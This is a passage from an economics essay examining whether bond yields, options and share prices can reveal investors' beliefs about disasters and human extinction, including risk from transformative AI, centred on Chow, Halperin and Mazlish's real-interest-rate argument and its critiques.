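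Company bonds show the same pattern. As Barro and Ursua explain, the safest companies tend to default only in the worst economic times, when a loss hurts investors most, so they demand a higher yield than the chance of default alone would justify.

The gap is easier to see with catastrophe bonds, because specialist firms estimate the probability separately. An insurer sells these bonds to pass on the risk of, say, a Florida hurricane. Investors earn a high yield, but lose some or all of their money if a sufficiently bad hurricane strikes. The firms use storm records and data on buildings to estimate the expected loss. The spread, which is the extra yield over a safe investment, has usually been larger than that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 2% a year and the spread is 6%. Someone who assumed that investors only wanted to break even would put the expected loss at 6%, three times the firms'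 estimate.

Scarce consumption can't explain most of this difference, since a hurricane in Florida hardly changes what the average American consumes. A more plausible explanation is that relatively few investors buy these bonds, so each bears a lot of hurricane risk and wants to be paid for it. They may also distrust the models, or want compensation because the bonds are hard to sell. There is no standard markup that an analyst could remove from every price to find the probability. For hurricanes, the loss models at least provide a second estimate, based on many past storms.

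### Separating beliefs from valuations

If the actual probability cannot be read off directly, researchers may still be able to estimate it from several prices together, or without using prices. They have tried both for survivable disasters.

One approach uses put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. A put on the whole stock market at a price far below today's level pays out only in a crash, so its cost should rise when investors fear one. To turn that cost into a probability, researchers have to assume how bad the crash would be and how much investors would value the payout. According to Huang, Jin and Zhou, in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, Barro and Liao used such options to estimate disaster probabilities that peaked at 42% in 2008. Another estimate based on asset prices, by Jessica Wachter, peaked at 14% in 1920.

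The 2008 figure could be right even though no disaster followed. In the samples that Barro and Ursua studied, no country's output or consumption fell by as much as 10% in the recession of 2008 and 2009, but that would have been the more likely outcome even if the chance of disaster was 42%. The more serious problem, Huang and colleagues argue, is circularity. If economists take the probability of disaster from asset prices and then use it to test whether fear of disasters explains those prices, the explanation will fit whether or not it is true.

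Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the probability from consumption alone, using national accounts for 42 countries going back as far as 1833. In their model, each country moves between normal times and disasters, and a disaster that affects the whole world can set off others in individual countries. The probabilities can change from year to year. The model identifies world disasters around both world wars and in the early 1930s, but not in 2008. After estimating the probabilities, they find that a risk aversion of 5.2 would make asset returns consistent with them.

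This avoids the circularity, but a danger that never materialised, such as a nuclear war in 1962, has little visible effect on consumption. The method can measure disasters that resemble past ones, but not what investors believed about something new.

In *The Recovery Theorem* (2015), the financial economist Stephen Ross argued that, under certain assumptions, one can work out both the actual probabilities and how much investors value money in each state from prices alone.

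Imagine an economy with no long-run growth that is either normal or in a slump, with half the normal consumption. In a normal year, the chance of a slump next year is 1%. In a slump, the chance that it continues is 50%. Risk aversion is 3, and people value next year's wellbeing at 98% of this year's. These are the prices of contracts that pay £1 next year:

| State today | Pays only if next year is normal | Pays only if next year is a slump |
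|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.0p | 7.8p |
| Slump | 6.1p | 49.0p |

An analyst who sees only these four prices has four things to find: the chance of a slump from each starting point, the discount for impatience, and how much more valuable money is in a slump. The probabilities in each row must add up to one, which gives two equations:

0.9702 + 0.0784/v = β

0.06125v + 0.49 = β

Here v is the value of money in a slump compared with normal times, and β is the discount for waiting a year. The only positive solution is v = 8 and β = 0.98, which gives actual probabilities of 1% and 50%. Ross showed that the same reasoning works with any finite number of states, as long as the economy can get from any state to any other. Analysts can't observe slump prices in a normal year, so they have to infer the second row from options that expire at different dates.

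Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman objected in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016) that Ross's assumptions rule out permanent shocks. In the example, consumption recovers after a slump, but in Barro's model the loss is permanent. If consumption halves, money becomes eight times as valuable as it was the year before, whether or not the year before was also a disaster. The two rows of prices are then identical, and the equations give v = 1. Ross's method would therefore imply that investors value money equally in both states, and would give the risk-neutral probability as the actual one. If the actual chance that consumption halves were 1%, the method would give 7.5%.

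To use the method, an analyst must therefore already know whether people expect to recover from a disaster. Even an analyst who knows this faces another problem when extinction is added to the example. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of ending each year, whatever the state of the economy. All four prices then fall by 1%. Because the method still assumes that the probabilities in each row add up to one, it gives the correct chance of a slump if humanity survives, but treats the lower prices as a result of impatience. Its estimate of β, about 0.97, combines impatience and the extinction hazard.

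## Whether prices can separate one cause of extinction from another

A government choosing between laboratory safety and AI safeguards needs to know which danger is greater, so an estimate of the total extinction risk is not enough. Market prices contain even less information about each cause's share of that risk than about the total.

The total hazard is a sum:

δ = δ(AI) + δ(pandemic) + δ(nuclear war) + δ(asteroid) + δ(everything else)

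Each term is the yearly hazard from one cause. The terms add up to the total hazard even if the causes are related, because humanity can go extinct only once. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, forecasters could count this under either AI or pandemics without changing the total, as long as they did not count it under both.

If δ is the sum of the yearly extinction hazards from each cause, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), so the hazards affect the price of a payment due in T years only through their sum. For example, moving a hypothetical 0.2 percentage points of yearly hazard from pandemics to AI would not change the price of the thirty-year bond that would cost £52 if there were no extinction risk.

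| | Pandemics more dangerous | AI more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| AI, per year | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Engineered pandemic, per year | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Nuclear war, per year | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Asteroid, per year | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Total, per year | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Price of the bond | £45 | £45 |
| Chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Chance that a pandemic does | 8.4% | 2.8% |

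Shares and houses would also cost the same in both columns, provided the hazards have the same timing and the surviving worlds are alike. Nor would prices move if investors became more worried about AI on the same day that a new vaccine made them equally less worried about pandemics.

Economic models of extinction usually don't distinguish between causes. Barro uses a single probability to cover both nuclear war and asteroids. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, discusses natural dangers as well as AI and bioterrorism. But its formula for social welfare has one survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, whatever caused the extinction.

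The total risk of extinction sets an upper limit on the risk from any one cause. If an analyst knew that the total risk was 0.3% a year, the risk from AI could not be 1% a year.

### What a complete record of deaths leaves open

Medical statisticians face a similar problem, called competing risks. A patient with a weak heart might die of heart disease or pneumonia, and whichever comes first prevents anyone from observing when the other would have caused death. Suppose a hospital wants to know how much longer its patients would live if it prevented pneumonia. Prevention could add many years of life if the two diseases kill independently, but very few if pneumonia mostly kills people who were about to die of heart disease.

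Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that death records cannot show whether causes of death are independent. In his model, each individual has a potential survival time for every cause, which is the age at which that cause would kill if it were the only one. The individual dies at the earliest of these ages. Tsiatis showed that any exact record of how many individuals die of each cause at each age could have been produced by a set of independent causes. Many sets of related causes could also have produced it, and they differ in what would happen if one cause disappeared. So even if a model with independent causes fits the records perfectly, this is no evidence that the causes are independent.

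In one of Tsiatis's examples, 37% of animals would live past age 10 (in arbitrary units) if the first of two diseases were the only one. However, animals that could survive one disease for a long time tend to die early from the other. A statistician with perfect records who wrongly assumed that the diseases were independent would calculate 14% instead of 37%.

The records do show how often each cause kills while the others are present. *A nonparametric instrumental approach to endogeneity in competing risks models* (2021) distinguishes these rates from the potential survival times. Researchers can recover only the rates, and only if they compare similar cases.

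The difference matters for extinction too. Someone who knew every hazard in the left-hand column of the table still could not tell from those alone how much eliminating pandemics would reduce the risk. Pandemics account for 8.4 percentage points of a 13.9% chance of extinction within thirty years. Without them, the chance would be 5.8% if the causes are independent. But it could be as low as 5.6%, if every world that a pandemic would have ended lasted the full thirty years, or still 13.9%, if another cause soon ended all of those worlds. The causes might be related, since a society careless enough to let a deadly pathogen escape might also be careless with AI. Lo and Wilke (2022), in *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*, likewise describe the worst-case limits as wide when causes are related.

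A market analyst starts with much less than Tsiatis's statistician:

| Observer | What they see | What they can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician with full records | Time and cause of each death | How often each cause kills while the others are present |
| Statistician with dates only | Time of each death | The total death rate |
| Market analyst who knows growth, risk aversion and the chance of survivable disasters | Asset prices | The sum of impatience and the total hazard that investors expect |

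*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which the negative result no longer holds if statisticians also have data on individuals' characteristics. Suppose some animals receive a vaccine that affects only pneumonia. If pneumonia and heart disease are independent, the vaccine should not change the rate of heart deaths among animals still alive. If that rate rises, pneumonia had probably been killing animals that had weak hearts.

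This assumes that the vaccine has no direct effect on the heart. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) says that researchers cannot test assumptions strong enough to give more informative answers. However, *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) shows that some of these assumptions have consequences that data can contradict. Failing such a test would be evidence against an assumption, though passing it would not prove the assumption true.

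There is only one humanity, so nobody can protect some civilisations from one danger and compare them with others. The closest substitute in financial markets is news that affects only one danger, such as a treaty that removes nuclear missiles. But prices might respond to such news partly because the treaty also changes the futures in which people survive.

### The worlds that each danger leaves behind

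Moving risk from pandemics to AI left prices unchanged because the example kept the surviving worlds the same. In reality, a technology that could produce a pandemic fatal to everyone could also produce smaller outbreaks. Tension between nuclear powers may lead to a limited war, and AI that doesn't kill anyone may make people much richer.

Suppose investors think a pandemic that cuts consumption by a third is twice as likely as one that kills everyone. If they move 0.2 percentage points of extinction hazard from pandemics to AI, they also remove a 0.4% yearly chance of the survivable pandemic. At a risk aversion of 2, this raises the interest rate by about 0.5 percentage points. If more powerful AI also adds 0.1 percentage points to expected growth, the rate rises by another 0.2 points. The total extinction hazard is still 0.5% a year, but an analyst who attributed the whole rise in the rate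 to extinction would conclude that the hazard had more than doubled.

Comparing the share prices of different companies could show which danger investors were reacting to. Life insurers would pay more claims after a pandemic that killed millions. Chipmakers would sell more in an AI boom, and defence firms would get more orders if governments feared a war. If insurers' shares fell sharply after a report about engineered viruses while chipmakers' shares did not move, investors would probably be more worried about pandemics.

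US share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have reflected fear of nuclear war in particular. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Finer, who compared US companies using intelligence assessments that were secret at the time. Shares fell more at companies whose headquarters were more exposed to missiles in Cuba, a pattern that fear of an ordinary recession would be unlikely to produce.

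But the pattern could only come from wars that would destroy some headquarters and not others, so it doesn't show how likely investors thought extinction was.

Chow and colleagues also cite a study by Burdekin and Siklos, who used daily share prices from the US, Canada and Mexico. They concluded that investors saw very little risk that the crisis would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Widespread fear of imminent extinction should have lowered all share prices, so this is some evidence against such fear, but investors might also have ignored a risk they could not hedge.

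### From news about AI to a probability of extinction

Even if a company's share price shows that AI has become more powerful, converting this into a probability of extinction requires an estimate of how likely humanity is to go extinct if transformative AI is developed.

Take a claim on a chipmaker's dividend in thirty years and a bond due on the same date. Comparing their prices shows, at best, how likely investors think an AI boom is if humanity survives. Suppose an analyst works out that this probability has risen from 10% to 15%. The implied probability of extinction from AI depends on the conversion rate:

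| Share of AI futures that end in extinction | Extinction from AI, before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 13.0% |

The price of the claim relative to the bond is the same in every row. No contract can directly supply the missing number, because insurance against extinction is worthless.

The price of the bond itself cannot separate extinction risk from faster growth either. With a risk aversion of 2, and 1% growth if there is no boom, the news might lower the bond's price by 4.3%. That drop would fit a boom with 3% growth in which one AI future in ten ends in extinction just as well as a boom with 3.6% growth and no extinction risk.

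*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI scenarios, makes the conversion rate explicit. In one version of its model, the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises the hazard by the same amount each year. The expected time until extinction is

√(π / 2εg)

Here g is the growth rate with AI, and ε is the strength of the link between consumption and the hazard. With growth of 10% a year and ε = 0.001, the hazard rises by 0.01 percentage points each year and humanity lasts about 125 years on average. With ε = 0.01, the average falls to about 40 years. A chipmaker's share price may contain information about g, but ε has to be estimated from other evidence, such as research on how AI systems behave.

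The same problem arises with pandemics. If an insurer's share price showed that the yearly chance of a severe outbreak had risen by one percentage point, the rise in the yearly chance of extinction would depend on how many severe outbreaks kill everyone. It would be 0.1 percentage points if one in ten does, and 0.001 if one in a thousand does. Insurers have no commercial reason to work out which fraction is right, because after an extinction there would be no insurers left to pay claims.

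Chipmakers' shares are also a poor measure of AI progress. Chow and colleagues point out that AI companies might have promised to give away profits above some limit, or that a government might seize them. The company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly traded. And even if AI raises future profits, it may also raise the interest rate investors use to discount them, so share prices could move either way. In the US data that Andrews and Farboodi study, shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA mostly moved no differently around the release of new AI models than around randomly chosen dates.

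Company spending may be more informative than share prices. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending suggests that managers expect AI to be very profitable. But a project earns a profit only if customers survive to buy from it, so managers can be confident of profits if humanity survives and still fear that AI will end it. They might also invest because they expect a competitor to build the same technology if they do not.

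### Steady dangers and dangerous decades

Bonds of different lengths could distinguish a steady danger, such as asteroids, from one concentrated in a particular period, as the danger from AI might be. Suppose every yield is 2% without extinction risk, and compare a steady asteroid hazard of 0.33% a year with an AI hazard of 1% a year that begins in ten years and lasts for ten. (The asteroid hazard is far too high to be realistic, but it makes the total risk over thirty years the same in both cases.)

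| | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction risk | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Steady asteroid hazard | 2.33% | 2.33% | 2.33% |
| AI hazard in years 10 to 20 | 2.00% | 2.50% | 2.33% |
| No extinction risk, but faster growth in years 10 to 20 | 2.00% | 2.50% | 2.33% |

The thirty-year yield is the same with either hazard, but the twenty-year yield is higher with the AI hazard. An analyst can use two yields to calculate a forward rate, which is the yearly return on lending between two future dates. With the AI hazard, the forward rate is 3% for years 10 to 20 and 2% for the decades before and after. The asteroid hazard raises every forward rate equally, so an analyst cannot distinguish it from slightly greater impatience by looking at yields.

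Even a clear bump need not mean danger, as the last row of the table shows. If investors have a risk aversion of 2 and expect growth to be half a percentage point faster in those ten years, every yield is the same as with the AI hazard. Faster growth is likely to be confused with danger because AI could first speed up growth in the same years that it might be most dangerous.

A claim on the whole economy's consumption would help to distinguish faster growth from extinction risk. Faster growth would raise the claim's value relative to a bond due on the same date, whereas an extinction risk unrelated to growth would not. Company shares are an imperfect substitute, since profits can rise much faster or slower than consumption. Even if the analyst could rule out faster growth, the bump might reflect a temporary danger from pandemics or nuclear war instead of AI.

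Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates to isolate a different influence, uncertainty about long-run growth. In their model, this uncertainty lowers distant forward rates more than nearer ones, because an error in the growth rate matters more the longer it lasts. A change in expected growth or in the extinction hazard shifts all the forward rates they use by the same amount. For an average AI model release, they estimate a common fall of 0.098 percentage points. At a risk aversion of 2, this fall could mean that investors lowered their estimates of the yearly hazard by 0.098 points, of yearly growth by 0.049 points, or some combination of the two.

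An analyst would also need to know what pattern to look for. The hazard in *The Economics of p(doom)* keeps rising as long as consumption grows, and in another version of the model it levels off. Neither version would produce a bump lasting a single decade. The Federal Reserve's estimates of real yields, which Andrews and Farboodi use, stop at twenty years, so a danger that begins later would not affect them.

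### Extinction or unlimited abundance

Prices may not even show whether investors expect extinction or unlimited abundance. In the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, both have the same effect on prices, because people who already have all they want gain nothing from being repaid.

Even limited abundance can cause this confusion. At a risk aversion of 2, an extra pound matters only one ten-thousandth as much to someone whose consumption has grown a hundredfold. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as AI that causes growth of more than 30% a year, and at that rate consumption would grow a hundredfold in about 18 years. If investors saw a 10% chance of such wealth by the time a bond matured, and no change in consumption otherwise, the bond's price would fall by just under 10%, compared with 10% for a 10% chance of extinction.

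The prices of other assets might reveal abundance, as long as it has some limit. In the same example, a claim on a fixed share of total consumption would pay a hundred times as much in the rich future. With a risk aversion of 1, the larger payment would exactly offset the lower value of money, so the claim would keep its full price while the bond lost 9.9%. An analyst could then rule out extinction as the only explanation. But with a risk aversion of 2, the claim would also lose 9.9%, too close to the bond's loss for real data to show a difference.

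Money might also stay valuable if new products keep appearing, as in work by the economist Philip Trammell. Chow and colleagues suggest that land could become much more expensive if AI can replace workers but not land. People who already had all the manufactured goods they wanted might still pay for a house in a better place. If investors expect money to stay valuable, abundance would not lower bond prices the way extinction does, and a fall in the price of every asset would be more worrying. But bond prices alone do not show whether investors expect this.

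## Reading AI risk from the level of real interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum that does not require anyone to tell extinction from abundance, because its conclusion is that investors expected neither:

1. If investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, long-term real interest rates would be high, because people who will soon be rich have little reason to save.
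2. If investors expected AI to cause extinction, those rates would also be high, because nobody would be left to use the savings.
3. Long-term real rates are low.
4. So investors expect neither outcome before the bonds mature.

The thirty-year real yield in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, the UK government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating it and anyone who saw the mistake could profit.

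Their academic version of November 2023 covers only two outcomes, growth above 30% a year and human extinction. Many futures involve neither, such as one where AI raises growth to 5% or causes a war that most people survive. Halperin said in 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

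The interest-rate formula predicts that extremely fast growth or a very high extinction risk would raise real rates enormously. With impatience of 1%, a risk aversion of 1 and certain growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If growth were 30%, the rate would be 31%. With growth still at 2%, the rate would reach 31% only if the extinction hazard were 28% a year, which means a 94% chance of extinction within ten years.

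### From AI forecasts to an interest rate

Few people expect 30% growth to start immediately, so Chow and colleagues also worked out what more gradual forecasts imply. They took the yearly chance of transformative AI from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who bases her forecasts on trends in computing power. The chance is 2% a year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. In their model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until the technology arrives. There is then a 15% chance that humanity ends and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%.

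Adding transformative AI to the model raises its thirty-year real rate from 2.8% to 5.9%. Most of the increase comes from the chance that a bond's repayment will be worth little because transformative AI has arrived. Cotra's yearly probabilities add up to about a 63% chance that it arrives by 2052. If a repayment were worthless whenever transformative AI had arrived by then, investors would pay 63% less for a thirty-year bond, and its yield would rise by 3.3 percentage points.

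This also explains why the chance of misalignment hardly matters in the model. Raising it from zero to 100% only moves the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%, since a repayment is worth almost as little to someone who has become fabulously rich as to someone who is dead. The timing matters much more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
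| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's forecast) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Real yields had never gone above 5% in the countries that Chow and colleagues studied, so Chow and colleagues say that investors were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines.

The table gives increases over the real rate that would prevail without AI, which nobody can observe. The model puts that rate at 2.8%, well above the actual rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model's simplicity, and reasonably prefer to rely on the difference that AI makes. But if the rate without AI would have been −1.5%, then 1.6% is what Cotra's forecast implies. A real rate that low is plausible, since the ten-year US real yield was below −1% in March 2022. A rate of −11% is much harder to believe, but the rate without AI would have to be that low if investors saw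 a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027.

### Growth and real rates across countries

The first premise depends on people saving less when they expect faster growth. To test this, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Their survey data cover 89 countries, but not all of these countries issue inflation-linked bonds. For those that don't, they subtracted forecast inflation and an estimate of default risk from ordinary bond yields.

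Countries and years with higher expected growth had higher real rates. An extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher when measured with inflation-linked bonds, but only about 0.2 points higher with ordinary bonds. Comparing levels could mislead if some countries have permanently higher rates for other reasons, so Chow and colleagues also compared changes between surveys, and over two and five years. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53.

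If that average held for explosive growth, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 percentage points. This is half of what the simple formula gives, but it would still be obvious.

The link between expected growth and real rates may not hold for the 28-point change on which the argument depends, since the evidence comes mostly from small changes. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because interest rates are hard to measure at volatile times. They report that the signs stay the same when these cases are included. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

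The comparisons also don't show that higher expected growth causes higher rates, because a third factor, such as an ageing population, could lower both. Chow and colleagues planned to test for causation using surprise announcements of valuable patents, which should change growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but their 2023 paper lists the test as in progress.

Their simplest evidence is a comparison of real yields with later growth in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where inflation-linked bonds have existed longest. Growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster when yields were higher. But these periods overlap, and the four economies tend to boom and slump together, so the graph has far fewer independent observations than points.

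### Do people who fear death save less?

The best evidence for the second premise comes from people's expectations about their own deaths. Chow and colleagues describe how, when a new AIDS therapy became available in some parts of Malawi before others, people whose life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about their survival invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them how long they could expect to live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

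These studies have fairly convincing designs, because the timing of a treatment or a diagnosis is partly luck. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle surveyed Americans about their chances of survival and found that pessimists saved a smaller share of their income, even after accounting for risk preferences, cognitive ability and social and economic background. This evidence is weaker, because pessimists may differ from optimists in other ways that the survey misses. For example, someone who plans badly might both save little and give gloomy answers about the future.

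All of these people expected the rest of the world to survive. A lender with Huntington's disease can still leave a bond to a child. Extinction would remove that reason to save, so expecting it could reduce saving more. But someone who skips college also borrows less, which lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the interest rate for the whole economy may not rise when individuals save less.

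Fear of nuclear war is a closer match, because a nuclear war would threaten everyone at once. The economist Joel Slemrod compared the US private saving rate during the Cold War with the Doomsday Clock and opinion polls about the risk of nuclear war. In a separate study, he compared saving and fear of war across 19 rich countries in the 1980s. He and the political scientist Bruce Russett analysed a 1990 survey of 431 Americans.

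Chow and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the results. In their 2023 post, they say that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. In the later paper, they say that both the 1990 survey and the comparison over time linked more fear to more saving, while the comparison across countries suggested the opposite. The title of Russett and Slemrod's article, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, supports the post's account. The Doomsday Clock may have caused the confusion. More minutes to midnight mean less danger, so a positive correlation between minutes and saving would mean that people saved more when they were less afraid.

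If the post is right, these studies weakly support the second premise. Saving during the Cold War also changed with taxes, inflation and the age of the population. Nineteen countries are too few to rule out such explanations, and in a survey, anxious people may save less because they are poorer or younger. People who expected to survive a nuclear war also had reason to save more, so a fall in saving suggests that the fear of dying or losing savings outweighed the wish to prepare.

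### Saving for the worlds that survive

Some people doubt that anyone would spend more because they expected extinction soon. A losing card player should assume that the next card will save the game, because no other card can help. Savers may likewise ignore the futures in which they die and plan for the ones in which they live.

The comparison fails because the card player gives up nothing by hoping for a lucky card, whereas a saver gives up consumption today. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity ends next year, and that incomes otherwise stay the same. In an example from Chow and colleagues, someone who borrows $10 at zero interest then expects to repay only $5. Lenders would break even only if they charged 100% interest, so that they received $20 if humanity survived. Saving for the world in which humanity survives can still be sensible, but it is worth half as much because that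 world is half as likely as before.

This shows only how people with consistent preferences would behave. If most savers ignore the risk of extinction, as Peter Berezin advised investors to do in 2022, real rates will stay low however large the risk is.

### Fears that push the other way

The argument also fails if investors who expect transformative AI save more because they fear something else. Chow and colleagues consider one such fear, that the economy will stop growing. With a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, the thirty-year rate in their model still rises by 2.1 percentage points, compared with about 3 without that risk.

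A collapse would have a much stronger effect. Suppose a collapse would leave consumption in thirty years at half of today's level, whereas normal growth of 1.8% a year would raise it by about 70%. At a risk aversion of 2, a pound would be worth about twelve times as much after the collapse as after normal growth. If investors saw a 63% chance of AI that makes repayments worthless, slightly less than a 6% chance of collapse would leave the bond's price unchanged. At a risk aversion of 1, that chance would have to be 26%.

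A belief in shorter timelines is harder to reconcile with an unchanged bond price. If investors put a 50% chance on transformative AI within ten years, and the same yearly chance afterwards, only 12.5% of futures would pass thirty years without it. With a risk aversion of 2, about two thirds of those futures would have to end in collapse to keep the bond's price unchanged. With a 50% chance within five years, the price would be about 80% lower even if every remaining future ended in collapse. The argument is therefore much better at ruling out a widespread belief in imminent transformative AI than a belief that it will arrive some time in the next few decades.

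### New goods

Another objection is that much of economic growth consists of new products. Someone in 1900 with a modern income could not have bought antibiotics or a flight to Australia. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses this point against Chow and colleagues, arguing that growth "is not really one thing".

If new goods keep extra consumption valuable as people get richer, as in Trammell's work, people have no reason to save less before a boom. Chow and colleagues accept that aligned AI would not affect the real rate in this case. But if new goods offset only half of the usual decline in the value of extra consumption, 30% growth would still give a real rate of about 16%, so the objection holds only if the offset is nearly complete.

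If AI-driven growth would barely raise interest rates, low rates can only be evidence about extinction, and weak evidence even about that. Under Cotra's forecast, with a 63% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and a 15% chance that it then ends humanity, the total chance of extinction is about 9.5%. That would raise the thirty-year yield by only 0.33 percentage points, which is too small to notice among everything else that moves yields.

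### Two models with opposite results

Both premises assume that everyone shares the gains from AI. Chow and colleagues agree that unequal gains would weaken the effect on interest rates, but they argue that it would weaken only slightly because rich investors have the most influence on asset prices. If a few people expected to become extremely wealthy, they would want to spend more now, and rates would rise.

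The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models in which ownership and inequality matter more, and they give opposite results. In the first, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025), AI takes over work that people used to do, and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. A household's share of this AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology is invented, so households compete to be rich by then.

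If households' shares of AI labour are proportional to their wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before AI arrives, compared with about 3% without competition for those shares. The return on productive capital does not rise, because a household will accept a poor return from a factory if owning it also brings a bigger share of AI labour later. A loan that brings no such share has to pay more interest to attract lenders.

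In this model, expectations of AI raise interest rates by more than Chow and colleagues' argument requires, so low rates would be stronger evidence that investors did not expect AI. But high rates would be harder to interpret, since they could reflect competition for ownership rather than an expectation of explosive growth or extinction.

Maresca's second model removes the first premise altogether. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the safe real rate falls to nearly zero. The gap between the expected returns on shares and safe debt widens from 6 percentage points to more than 20. Bond yields fall slightly at all maturities, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

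A simpler example shows how fast growth and low rates can go together. Suppose every household has a 95% chance of consuming 14% more next year, and a 5% chance of losing its income from work and consuming half as much. Nobody can insure against the loss. Average consumption will rise by almost 11%. At a risk aversion of 3, an extra pound next year will be worth a third less than today to the households that gain and eight times as much to those that lose. On average it will be worth 4% more, so households will want to save more despite the growth.

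*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the investment firm PIMCO, reaches a similar view that AI may increase demand for safe assets for some years, even if it eventually raises growth. The paper forecasts how people will behave but doesn't measure what people who fear AI have done with their savings.

Under the second model, if expectations of AI lowered the real rate to nearly zero, an extinction hazard of 2% a year would raise it back to about 2%. Investors could then expect both an AI boom and a 45% chance of extinction within thirty years while the interest rate looked ordinary. The unusually large gap between shares and safe debt might indicate the boom, but not the hazard.

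### Who would bet on doom?

If none of these offsets applies and a few traders correctly expect AI to end humanity, low rates are a mistake that those traders can exploit, most obviously by betting that bond prices will fall. Chow and colleagues estimated how much money was at stake. Privately held US government debt was worth about $17 trillion, and its price would fall by about 4% for each percentage point that rates rose. A three-point rise would therefore cost its owners about $2 trillion, slightly more than half of it on bonds with over ten years to run. Chow and colleagues counted only those longer bonds and put the sum at $1 trillion. They argue that professional investors would be unlikely to ignore such an opportunity.

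A trader who bets against bonds because of extinction risk can profit only if other investors come to share that view while there is still time to spend the money. If the danger builds slowly and publicly, bond prices will fall before the catastrophe and the trader will profit, but the trader will earn nothing if extinction comes without warning. Chow and colleagues reply that this objection requires both a very sudden catastrophe and investors who fail to foresee it. These conditions can easily occur together, though, because a sudden catastrophe gives investors no warning.

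Borrowing avoids this problem because someone who expects the world to end can take out a long loan, spend the money now and probably never repay it, whether or not anyone else comes to agree. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists borrow to pay for AI safety research. However, few people can borrow at the rate the US government pays, and most lenders want regular repayments from the start, as well as collateral or a reliable income. Even someone certain the world will end can borrow perhaps a few times their yearly salary, which is too little to visibly affect a market worth trillions.

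Readers of the post raised further doubts. One argued that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about, and that hardly any traders had considered the probability of transformative AI. Another pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street does not make interest rate bets that could take years to pay off, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. Early traders might also persuade everyone who was open to the idea, and then wait years for prices to move again.

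Others replied that the arguments about AI were public and that investors had a strong incentive to study them. This reply has become stronger since 2023, as AI has become a central topic in financial news. But an investor can study AI closely to choose technology shares without forming a view on whether bonds will be repaid in 2053.

Commenters discussed the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case. US shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, almost four weeks after a post on the same forum had urged readers to worry about the virus. One commenter saw this as a clear market failure. Another noted that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for good evidence that the virus was spreading. Either way, the delay lasted only weeks and traders who had bet on a crash could collect within a month,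 neither of which would be true of a bet on extinction decades ahead.

### What the rise since 2022 could mean

Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.31% on 21 November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2024). It averaged 2.66% in April 2026, according to the bank's 2026 data. By 23 November 2026 it had reached 3.19%, and the ten-year yield was 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. Four days earlier, the US Treasury had sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

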